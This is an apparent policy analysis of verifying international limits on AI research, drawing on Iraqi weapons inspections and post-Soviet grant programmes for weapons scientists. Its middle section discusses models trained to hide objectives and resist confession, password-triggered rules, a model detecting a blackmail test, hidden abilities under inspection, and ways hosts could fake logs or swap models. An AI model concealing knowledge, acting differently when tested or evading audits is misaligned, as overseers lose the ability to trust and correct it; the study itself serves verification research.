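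Kamel could also be wrong about his own field. He denied that Iraq had begun a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq had told the IAEA that it had. *Selective reading and choice friends*, a 2003 Asia Times article, reports that Iraq also released documents about the project after he defected.

His most important statement was that Iraq had no banned weapons left. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he told the inspectors, adding that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. The details were confused. Asked when Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, he first said after inspections began and, moments later, said before. An interviewer could reasonably have concluded that he was lying, but his central claim was apparently true.

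The British government told Parliament in October 1995 that the inspectors' latest reports took account of useful information from Kamel (Hansard, 1995). His defection also led Iraq to hand over a large collection of documents from a farm and to include much more detail in its later declarations.

These disclosures also showed how much Iraq had been hiding. According to UNMOVIC, after the defection inspectors questioned Iraq's information more closely and increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. Kamel accepted assurances from Baghdad and went home in early 1996, and Saddam's secret services killed him. His killing gave scientists reason to be wary when inspectors later asked to speak with them in private.

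### Private interviews under Resolution 1441

In November 2002, after almost four years without inspections, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. It let inspectors question anyone they chose, inside or outside the country, without an Iraqi official present, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad. It also required Iraq to name everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on its banned programmes.

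At first, no one UNMOVIC approached would talk to its inspectors alone. In January 2003 its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the 11 people approached would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). By 28 January UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews without success, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). One had come to the hotel chosen for the interview but brought an Iraqi official as a witness.

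Iraq had promised to encourage its scientists to accept private interviews. The first took place on 6 February and lasted three and a half hours, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003). The day before, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) notes that three people who had refused changed their minds just before Blix's next visit to Baghdad. More accepted in March, as war approached.

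| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | People who had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

By the final count in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), about one in four people had agreed. The timing of their agreement suggests that the Iraqi government's wishes mattered more than their own.

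Some interviews failed because of disputes over tape recorders. Reuters reported on 18 February that, after the first three interviews, the people UNMOVIC approached insisted on a recording. UNMOVIC refused. In March a chemical researcher became the fifth person within weeks whose interview fell through because of a condition they had set.

The IAEA was more flexible and allowed taping. It interviewed 17 people of its own choosing, and only two agreed to talk both alone and without a tape, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Even so, the report says most of the interviews significantly improved the agency's understanding of what Iraq could still do. An engineer can safely say on tape where a former colleague works now, and inspectors can check the answer, but a tape is a much greater obstacle for someone who wants to reveal a secret.

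The IAEA also had a list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces. The agency combined this list with interviews to trace the group that developed centrifuges from 1987 to 1991. Less than a third of its members remained at the company that succeeded it, and its core expertise appeared to have largely dispersed. This was better evidence than a denial, because building centrifuges takes a practised team and Iraq no longer seemed to have one.

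### Why scientists refused, and the plan to take them abroad

Blix thought interviewees might want an official present as proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. The Iraqi government said its scientists feared that inspectors would distort their words, according to IslamWeb's *Iraqi Scientists Refuse Solo Questioning* (2003). A witness or a tape would have protected them against both dangers. A scientist with nothing to hide therefore had much the same reason to refuse a private interview as one who knew of hidden weapons, so inspectors could learn very little from a refusal.

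Interviews abroad were meant to let scientists speak without fear. In January 2003 Iraq effectively ruled them out, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), which cites the Washington Post. Blix also had doubts, and had said publicly in December 2002 that the inspectors would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. A scientist who went abroad would have had to choose between going home to face the authorities and leaving for good, perhaps with relatives still in Iraq. A scientist hoping for asylum might also have been tempted to tell the inspectors what they wanted to hear.

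By March, Blix had accepted the idea of interviews abroad. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), he told the Security Council that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that he intended to request such interviews shortly. The IAEA had already settled where to hold them and what asylum guarantees it would need, and it had interviewed three Iraqi exiles. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March without having taken anyone abroad.

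### True denials that inspectors could not confirm

UNMOVIC's inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time they left. They had found some banned missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and questioned many of the scientists again, found no stockpiles either. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, as Kamel and other Iraqis had said.

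The scientists were not entirely truthful even about the destruction. According to UNMOVIC, they did not admit until the Survey Group questioned them in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place it had never declared. Iraq had destroyed the agent, as it claimed, but its account of where was false. That false account could have caused even an honest attempt to prove the destruction to fail. In early 2003 Iraq proposed measuring how much anthrax it had dumped at a site, but no measurement there could have accounted for material destroyed somewhere else.

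By mid-2007, UNMOVIC believed that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. Inspectors had doubted those declarations at the time, partly because Iraq had lied before and partly because in 1991 it had destroyed weapons without supervision, along with many of the records. Iraqi officials then had to reconstruct quantities from memory or by calculation, which made them look evasive even when they were being honest. UNMOVIC's reviewers concluded that proving a negative is "in many cases" a "mission impossible" for an inspected country.

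Denials are weak evidence even without a history of lying. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 70% chance that a state is hiding weapons. Scientists in an honest state always deny it, while each scientist in a cheating state has a 90% chance of denying it. One denial lowers the inspector's estimate only to 68%. Ten independent denials would lower it to 45%, but if the state has coached all ten scientists to give the same answer, they would lower it little more than one denial does.

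Detailed questions about the destruction could have been more informative. In early 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of people who had taken part, and inspectors could have asked each of them separately how many bombs there were, who transported them and where. Blix told the Security Council that these witnesses made private interviews even more important. He also reasoned that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, it must surely also have records of what they destroyed. The inspectors had to leave before they could question the people who had destroyed the anthrax.

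In June 2003 Blix warned against assuming either that weapons existed just because Iraq had not accounted for them or that they did not exist, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). He hoped that witnesses would now be able to speak freely.

### Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and access to one person

The IAEA's questions about Iran came to centre on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Revolutionary Guards officer. The agency identified him as a leading figure in the structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It asked to interview him, but Iran refused. Assassins killed him near Tehran in November 2020.

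Like Pasechnik and Alibek at Biopreparat, Fakhrizadeh would have known how the parts of the programme fitted together, so when Iran refused the IAEA access to him, the agency lost much more than one interview out of hundreds. The refusal did not prove that weapons work was continuing, since Iran would also have wanted to keep its past work secret. Iran could also argue that exposing its nuclear scientists endangered them, because assassins had already killed several.

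### Interview rights in an ordinary treaty

Inspectors had unusually strong powers in Iraq because the country had lost a war and the Security Council was threatening it with another. UNMOVIC thought the power to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for future inspections. States that join a treaty voluntarily tend to accept weaker inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets inspectors interview staff only with an official from the inspected state present, a condition UNMOVIC was trying to avoid.

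The convention is stronger on access to places because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a member state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Such an inspection could let inspectors meet the staff of an undeclared site. However, no party has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how much those staff would say in front of their government's representatives. The same paper suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews under an AI agreement to guard against misconduct, which could discourage candour in the same way.

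### Whom to ask and what they know

Kamel was a willing witness, but he could describe only what he knew. He knew a lot about sites, orders and people, but he could not remember the medical names of the diseases that Iraq had studied. When he said that the centrifuges used only 20 kilowatts, Zifferero thought he must mean megawatts. Inspectors needed the engineers to answer technical questions like that.

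They also had to identify those engineers. In December 2002 UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of people connected with its weapons programmes. Iraq's reply left out some people it had named in its earlier declaration. UNMOVIC could spot the omissions because it had kept the old lists, but it would have had no such check on an entirely new programme.

Inspectors then needed several people who had seen the same events. If three engineers separately describe the same failed experiment, they are probably speaking from memory, and if their accounts conflict, the inspector knows what to ask next. In a project where AI agents ran the experiments, there might be no engineers who remember them, and a researcher willing to talk might know only what the agents reported.

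## Inspecting an AI model in place of interviewing a scientist

If AI agents devised a laboratory's methods and ran its experiments, inspectors could question the model behind the agents and search the files they left. Unlike a scientist, a model has no family that a government could threaten, and inspectors can ask it the same question a thousand times. But the laboratory controls both the model and the files, so it could alter, delete or replace them before inspectors arrive.

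### Interviews under an AI agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors interview AI staff on neutral ground, with guarantees for the staff's safety. It rates such interviews as highly feasible within a year because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think staff who collude to deceive inspectors may struggle to be convincing, but say it is unclear how well interviews would work because that depends on how well people lie.

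Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect trade secrets. This suits rules where staff can answer yes or no when asked if the company complied, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it. It is less suited to a ban on restricted research, because an inspector who wants to know whether a training method breaks the ban may have to ask how the method works, and companies are especially keen to keep that from their rivals.

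The proposals differ on lie detection. Baker and colleagues say that better lie-detection technology would make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sponsoring research on lie detection and using the results to screen researchers and officials. It notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. It argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

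A perfect lie detector would still show only whether people believe what they say. A manager who thinks the agents were improving a permitted product would pass, even if the agents had also developed a forbidden training method.

Automation also makes ignorance less suspicious. If none of the people who designed a training method can explain it, they may be hiding something. But even honest researchers may be unable to explain a method that AI agents designed, so an inspector can infer less from their failure to do so.

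### What the laboratory's files could show

Inspectors who had a model's weights could test whether it can do restricted research, but they would learn much less about what it has done. Ordinary use does not change the weights of today's models, so an agent that invents a training method on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday unless somebody has saved the work in a file or trained the model on it. Much of a project's know-how may therefore be stored outside the weights, in notes, instructions and software that agents wrote for later agents. If the host withheld those files, inspectors could end up questioning a highly capable model that had no information about the project.

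Agents' logs are the closest equivalent to a scientist's memory. They can record the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran, the results and the reasoning it wrote down. A host could delete the logs or have another model write false ones. Genuine logs may also reveal less than they used to. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

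Inspectors can learn how a method works from its code even when nobody at the laboratory can explain it, and they could use automated review to search the code for forbidden techniques. But the host could keep any forbidden code somewhere else.

Experiment records would show which methods the laboratory tried and how well they worked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so searching their computers under a warrant may uncover such records. Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the experiments on hardware they trust. If a host had falsified 20 of 1,000 recorded experiments, inspectors who repeated 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of including at least one falsified experiment. But they could not detect experiments that the host never recorded this way.

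To find missing experiments, inspectors could compare the recorded work with the total that the laboratory's chips could have done. But Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer reports as 10^25 operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' work could therefore seem unaccounted for even at an honest laboratory, which would let a dishonest one hide forbidden experiments in the gap.

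### Deleting and copying files

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, but inspectors still have to travel to the site, and a host could remove digital evidence within a few hours. A host that keeps its files encrypted can make them all unreadable in moments by destroying the key. Chemical evidence can last much longer. Inspectors in Iraq detected traces of VX years after it was produced.

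Copying is nearly as quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 400 gigabits a second, which Scher and Thiergart give as a standard speed between chips in a data centre, the host could copy it to another machine in 40 seconds. They also consider limiting connections between groups of chips to one megabit a second, to prevent large training runs. At that speed the same copy would take about six months. Such a limit on a data centre's outside connections would make it hard to send a model out over the network, though staff could still carry it out on a drive.

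Inspectors could make deletion easier to notice by collecting hashes in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so a laboratory could submit a hash of its logs every day without revealing its secrets. If an inspector later asked for the logs of 3 March, the laboratory would have to produce files that matched that day's hash, so it could not rewrite them, and it would have to explain why if it had deleted them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a similar signed ledger for code. However, inspectors could not tell from a hash whether the records were complete or true when the laboratory made it.

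Hashes also cannot show that no other copy of a model exists. If a state deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors, the inspectors would know only that one copy was gone. An honest state would have much the same trouble as Iraq did in proving that it had nothing left.

### Proving which model is answering

A host could also show inspectors the wrong model. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, mentions that someone could sneak a weaker model into an evaluation. A cheating laboratory could similarly present a model that had never worked on the forbidden project.

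Scher and Thiergart's main solution is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip calculates a hash of the weights and code and signs it with a secret key. Inspectors compare this hash with one taken during training or everyday use, and if they match, the model is the same. Inspectors could confirm where the weights came from by repeating part of the training run and checking that it produces the expected result. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated the method was one to four years from being ready. They were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough, since a state that extracted the secret key could sign false hashes.

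Laboratories often adjust a model between testing and release, and even a tiny adjustment changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart therefore also suggest secure audit trails that record each change, so that inspectors can tell whether one model is a slightly modified version of another.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a mathematical alternative called FlashProve. The provider commits to a particular model, then attaches to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. Anthropic says such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. The main drawback is cost. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve* (2026) puts it at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. This would be too expensive for everyday use but affordable for an inspection. If 10,000 questions normally cost $100 to answer,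 they would cost between $7,000 and $9,500 with proofs.

A proof of this kind would stop a host from switching models during an interview. To show that the interviewed model also did the research, inspectors would need hashes or proofs from the time of the research.

### Experiments on models with secrets

Even the right model may not answer truthfully. Researchers study this problem by planting a secret in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), for example, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it.

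Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions that appeared in code in the prompt. The third tailored its advice to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

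The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. These techniques let the auditor identify the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. A random guess at gender would be right half the time, though, and the auditor had five guesses at each coded instruction. The techniques worked much less well on the secret word, but they improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

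Researchers had given these models simple secrets in a single round of training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied a case closer to a treaty violation, in which a model's own developers wanted it to hide something. Chinese companies train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they still have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions about censored topics ten times each and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model.

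Across its ten answers to each question, one Qwen model gave 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. Simpler techniques that needed no access to the weights also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No technique got rid of all the false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues could measure success because they already had the facts. An inspector looking for an unknown training method would have no facts to check the model's answers against. It might help to have the model check its own answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models were almost as good at spotting falsehoods as an uncensored one. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and one of the two confessed more often after true answers than after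 false ones.

The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

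| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that prompted it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote the beginnings of its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

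The averages combine very different results, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When models had learned from example conversations, the best tools had a smaller advantage over ordinary chat, and that advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training the models not to confess. A host that expected an inspection could choose the training that is hardest to audit and practise against the inspectors' known techniques.

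The scoring also suits research better than treaty verification. An investigator could make nine false accusations and still be scored as successful. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would accuse a model with nothing to find. A verifier needs that rate to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspectors might get around false answers by examining a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning Claude's activations into readable text. A second model then tries to reconstruct the activations from that text, which tests how much of their information the text captures.

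These tools would be the closest thing to a lie detector for AI, but they have similar reliability problems. In AuditBench, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. The rate stayed at about a third on models trained with example conversations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that an activation reader's stated confidence may not reflect the uncertainty in its own activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how further training can give an activation reader blind spots for particular concepts. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who trained the activation reader, because a host that trained it could create a blind spot on purpose.

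In December 2026 Lindsey reported that translating activations into text was proving practical and that Anthropic used such tools in its working monitors, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and the team had moved towards methods that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. Both teams study their own companies' models with full access, which a treaty inspector might not have.

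Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic translated Claude's activations into text during a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the text indicated that Claude had detected the simulation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites 2026 safety reports from Anthropic and Meta and warns that current evaluation methods are not robust to increasingly test-aware models. A model that recognised an inspection might hide abilities it uses in everyday work, whether or not the host intended this.

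Researchers are trying to detect when a model believes it is being evaluated but does not say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took activations from three depths of a specially trained model and asked an activation reader whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. It tried the two options in both orders, in case the reader tended to choose whichever came last. Inspectors could also disguise their questions as routine work and compare the model's behaviour with its earlier logs, provided hashes showed that the logs were unaltered and the model was the same.

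### Questioning identical copies

A scientist remembers earlier interviews and can keep a story consistent, but inspectors can put each question to a fresh copy of a model that has no record of the other answers. They can also change a question one word at a time to see which changes affect the answer. If a secret appeared in 1% of a model's answers, 300 questions would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, though inspectors would still have to recognise it among about 297 answers that did not reveal it.

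Questioning more copies of the model does not help if the host has trained it never to reveal the secret, because every copy has had the same training.

Fear is less of an obstacle when questioning an AI model than it was when interviewing Iraq's scientists. However, a government can retrain a model, which may be easier than silencing a whole research group.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could record everything an agent does at work, while a researcher could object to the same surveillance on privacy grounds. Companies would probably object most strongly, because an inspector who could ask a model anything might learn trade secrets, and one who took away the weights would have the product itself.

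Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties could jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that examines the model and reports only whether it complies. Each side would have to trust that the bot was competent, that the other side had not tampered with it and that the model could not manipulate it. This is hard to establish for any AI system, so the parties would need to inspect the bot too.

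### AI systems as informants

An agreement could also require models to refuse or report forbidden work. Baker and colleagues briefly suggest that "AI whistleblowers" could replace some of the human whistleblowers lost to automation. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries take the behaviour specifications developers already use in training and add a rule against violating international agreements.

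The rule would be hard to teach a model because the terms of an AI agreement may change from year to year, while a ban on helping to make biological weapons can stay the same for decades. The model would have to keep up with the changes and still resist users who misrepresented the terms. A reporting system would also produce false alarms. If a laboratory ran a million agent tasks a week and agents wrongly reported one in 100,000, inspectors would receive ten false reports a week from that laboratory alone.

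The greater problem is that the host controls the training. Scher and Thiergart describe how the host could train a model to ignore the rule whenever someone enters a password, or retrain the finished model to remove the rule. Researchers have tried to make models resist such retraining, but mostly against attackers with less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training. A state might be willing to spend more than the original training cost. MIRI says that no existing defence can stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

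Inspectors could check that a host had taught the model the rule by repeating parts of the training, looking for hidden passwords in the training material, and confirming by hash that the laboratory was using the resulting model. Scher and Thiergart do not think testing the finished model would be enough, because current evaluations cannot establish how a model is inclined to behave. They tentatively estimate that it would take 1 to 100 years to make the whole approach work.

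Baker and colleagues see a benefit in the rule even if the host removes it, because the people who remove it become potential whistleblowers. But there might be very few of them. If five people knew, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking each year, the chance of a leak over three years would be 0.15%.

A covert project that trained its own model could leave the rule out. At a declared laboratory, inspectors could provide a channel for reports and check that it stayed open. The rule might then stop employees from using the company's approved agents for forbidden work without permission, because they would have to get around the rule or obtain another model.

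## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work after 1991

Interviews and inspections can show what weapons specialists have already done. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Western governments also tried to influence what such specialists would do next, by paying tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, many from weapons institutes, to do civilian research instead of selling their skills abroad. Governments that restricted AI research could make its researchers a similar offer. But unlike a weapons programme, which loses a scientist's skill when the scientist leaves, an AI laboratory could still have models that can do much of a departed researcher's work.

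### The fear of a brain drain

In February 1992 US secretary of state James Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010), written by a journalist who was there, reports that the laboratory's scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, told Baker that government money was running out. Avrorin gave him a long list of products the laboratory could make if it had investors, including artificial diamonds and fibre optics. Three days later Baker and Boris Yeltsin announced a centre to help weapons scientists move to civilian work.

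State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. A National Academies report gives $100 a month as the usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's salary in those years. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites estimates of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists. Western governments feared that some of them would work for Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists.

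The fear had some basis. Russian engineers did help Iran's missile programmes, according to Arms Control Wonk. GAO's *Biological Weapons* cites American officials who said that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to obtain expertise from former Soviet biological weapons institutes.

### How a grant worked

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992. A conflict between Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed its opening in Moscow until March 1994. A counterpart in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, began funding projects in 1995. The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired institutes with American companies in the hope of creating lasting private-sector jobs.

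To get a grant from one of the centres, a team of scientists wrote a proposal that listed its members and their weapons experience. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify that experience. The centre then sent the proposal to the funding governments. In Washington, officials from several departments checked its scientific merit and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. Before one meeting in 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 suitable and funded 31.

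Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, put the average ISTC project at about $320,000 over 30 months. The centres paid scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. By 2001 a senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, while the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

Finding a civilian use for a military skill could take several attempts. Victor Vyshinsky's team had tested cruise missiles in a wind tunnel. They tried and failed to apply their expertise to drying timber and then to predicting floods. The ISTC finally paid them to study the turbulence that airliners leave behind at airports.

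By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, almost half of it from the United States. By 2010 the ISTC alone had allocated $836 million. It had given grants to 73,152 people by the end of 2009, which works out to about $11,400 per person, including equipment and overheads. The Kyiv centre has since put its total at more than $470 million for nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

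### A view into closed institutes

The grants also gave foreign governments a reason to visit. At least once during each project, the centre's specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with financial reports and looked at results. Between visits, they had informal contact with the team about once a week. Each American-funded team also worked with a Western scientist or company. In 1999 and 2000, US defence auditors carried out 84 further checks, some with technical experts who read the scientists' logbooks.

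GAO staff visited nine institutes, including the one at Obolensk that had kept Western visitors out of its plague laboratories in 1991. The contacts also helped outside researchers. Amy Smithson, who wrote the Stimson Center's *Toxic Archipelago*, met former biological weapons experts through the ISTC, and a chemical weapons institute let her spend a day interviewing its scientists.

Monitors could see only the work they were paying for, and they had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. The agreements gave monitors no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year, and did not forbid the scientists to work on weapons for their own institutes. Four biological institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme provided no access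 to their scientists.

### Russia and the United States withdraw

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC without giving a reason. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1bln Aid for Weapons Program* quotes Russia's ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the centre's founding: "the mission has been accomplished". Russia had become much richer, and its government found foreign aid embarrassing. A retired American general added that the Russian security service had long worried that scientists might reveal secrets in joint projects. Avrorin, who had shown Baker around in 1992, urged the government to stay.

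The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015 and the centre moved to Astana in Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. In January 2026 the United States began to withdraw from the Kyiv centre. A presidential memorandum published in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists it among dozens of bodies that the president considered contrary to American interests. The European Union still funds the Kyiv centre.

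Either side could therefore end the contact. Russia accepted foreign visitors while it needed the money, and the visits depended on that need more than on any treaty obligation.

### What the survey and the audit found

The best-known evidence on whether the grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. Ball said in her Wilson Center lecture that 12% of those who had received Western grants would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those who had not.

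The grants may not explain the whole gap, because scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who were turned down, but they made up only 12% of the sample, about 72 people. The nuclear ministry also kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. Because the ISTC programme paid for the survey, respondents who hoped for another grant had a reason to sound loyal.

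Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, better isolated the effect of money. The financier George Soros had funded grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, and Ganguli used the eligibility cutoff to compare those who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed. Near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and kept scientists in science. But these were not specifically weapons scientists, and somebody who stays in science may also keep skills a weapons programme could use.

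GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined whether money from the Energy Department's programme, which claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, reached the right people. In the 97 projects with complete payment records, 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid, or 54%, did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. GAO also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed to Soviet weapons.

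The 54% figure relies on participants' own declarations, and GAO did not choose the projects at random. Some participants may have hidden their weapons work. Officials at one American laboratory said that a team had orders not to discuss such work, although payment records showed that nothing had stopped its members from declaring it. Other teams may have exaggerated their weapons experience to qualify. One American official was confident that a Russian institute had worked on biological weapons, but the project's leader told the auditors that the institute never had, and the department cancelled the grant.

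Alessi and Lehman say the ISTC welcomed civilian scientists on projects because weapons scientists often needed help in unfamiliar fields. But the Energy Department's guidance required 60% of each team to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. Officials at ten institutes said the money had helped them recruit or keep younger scientists, so the programme may have helped some weapons institutes survive. In 2008 Congress learned that some institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

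Neither the survey nor the audit can show how much proliferation the grants prevented. If the grants caused the whole 13-point gap in the survey, then for every 10,000 scientists paid, 1,300 fewer would consider moving. If one in 100 of those would actually have moved, the grants kept 13 people at home; if one in ten would have, the grants kept 130. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because the centres counted the scientists they helped but not those who sold their skills. Even 13 could matter, since a few experienced specialists can supply the tacit knowledge that a new weapons programme lacks.

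### Paying AI researchers to change field

A similar program for AI could start with the people whom *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls high-risk researchers, who either have the expertise to do restricted research or do permitted work that closely resembles it. The paper suggests that a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI is tens of thousands. It lists 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions, including education and outreach for researchers, but none involves paying them to change fields.

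Eligibility would be easier to check than it was in Russia, where the government refused to provide scientists' CVs. AI companies have employment records, and some publish lists of the people who worked on a model. The new work could be testing AI systems, building verification tools or applying existing models to medicine. Officials would have to screen these projects much as they screened the satellite rocket, because a better way to test a model can also help a developer improve it.

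The cost would be far higher. The table uses two illustrative levels of annual pay, with 30,000 people standing for "tens of thousands".

| Group to be paid | People | Yearly cost at $300,000 each | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier development | 500 | $150 million | $500 million |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
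| Everyone relevant to frontier research | 30,000 | $9 billion | $30 billion |

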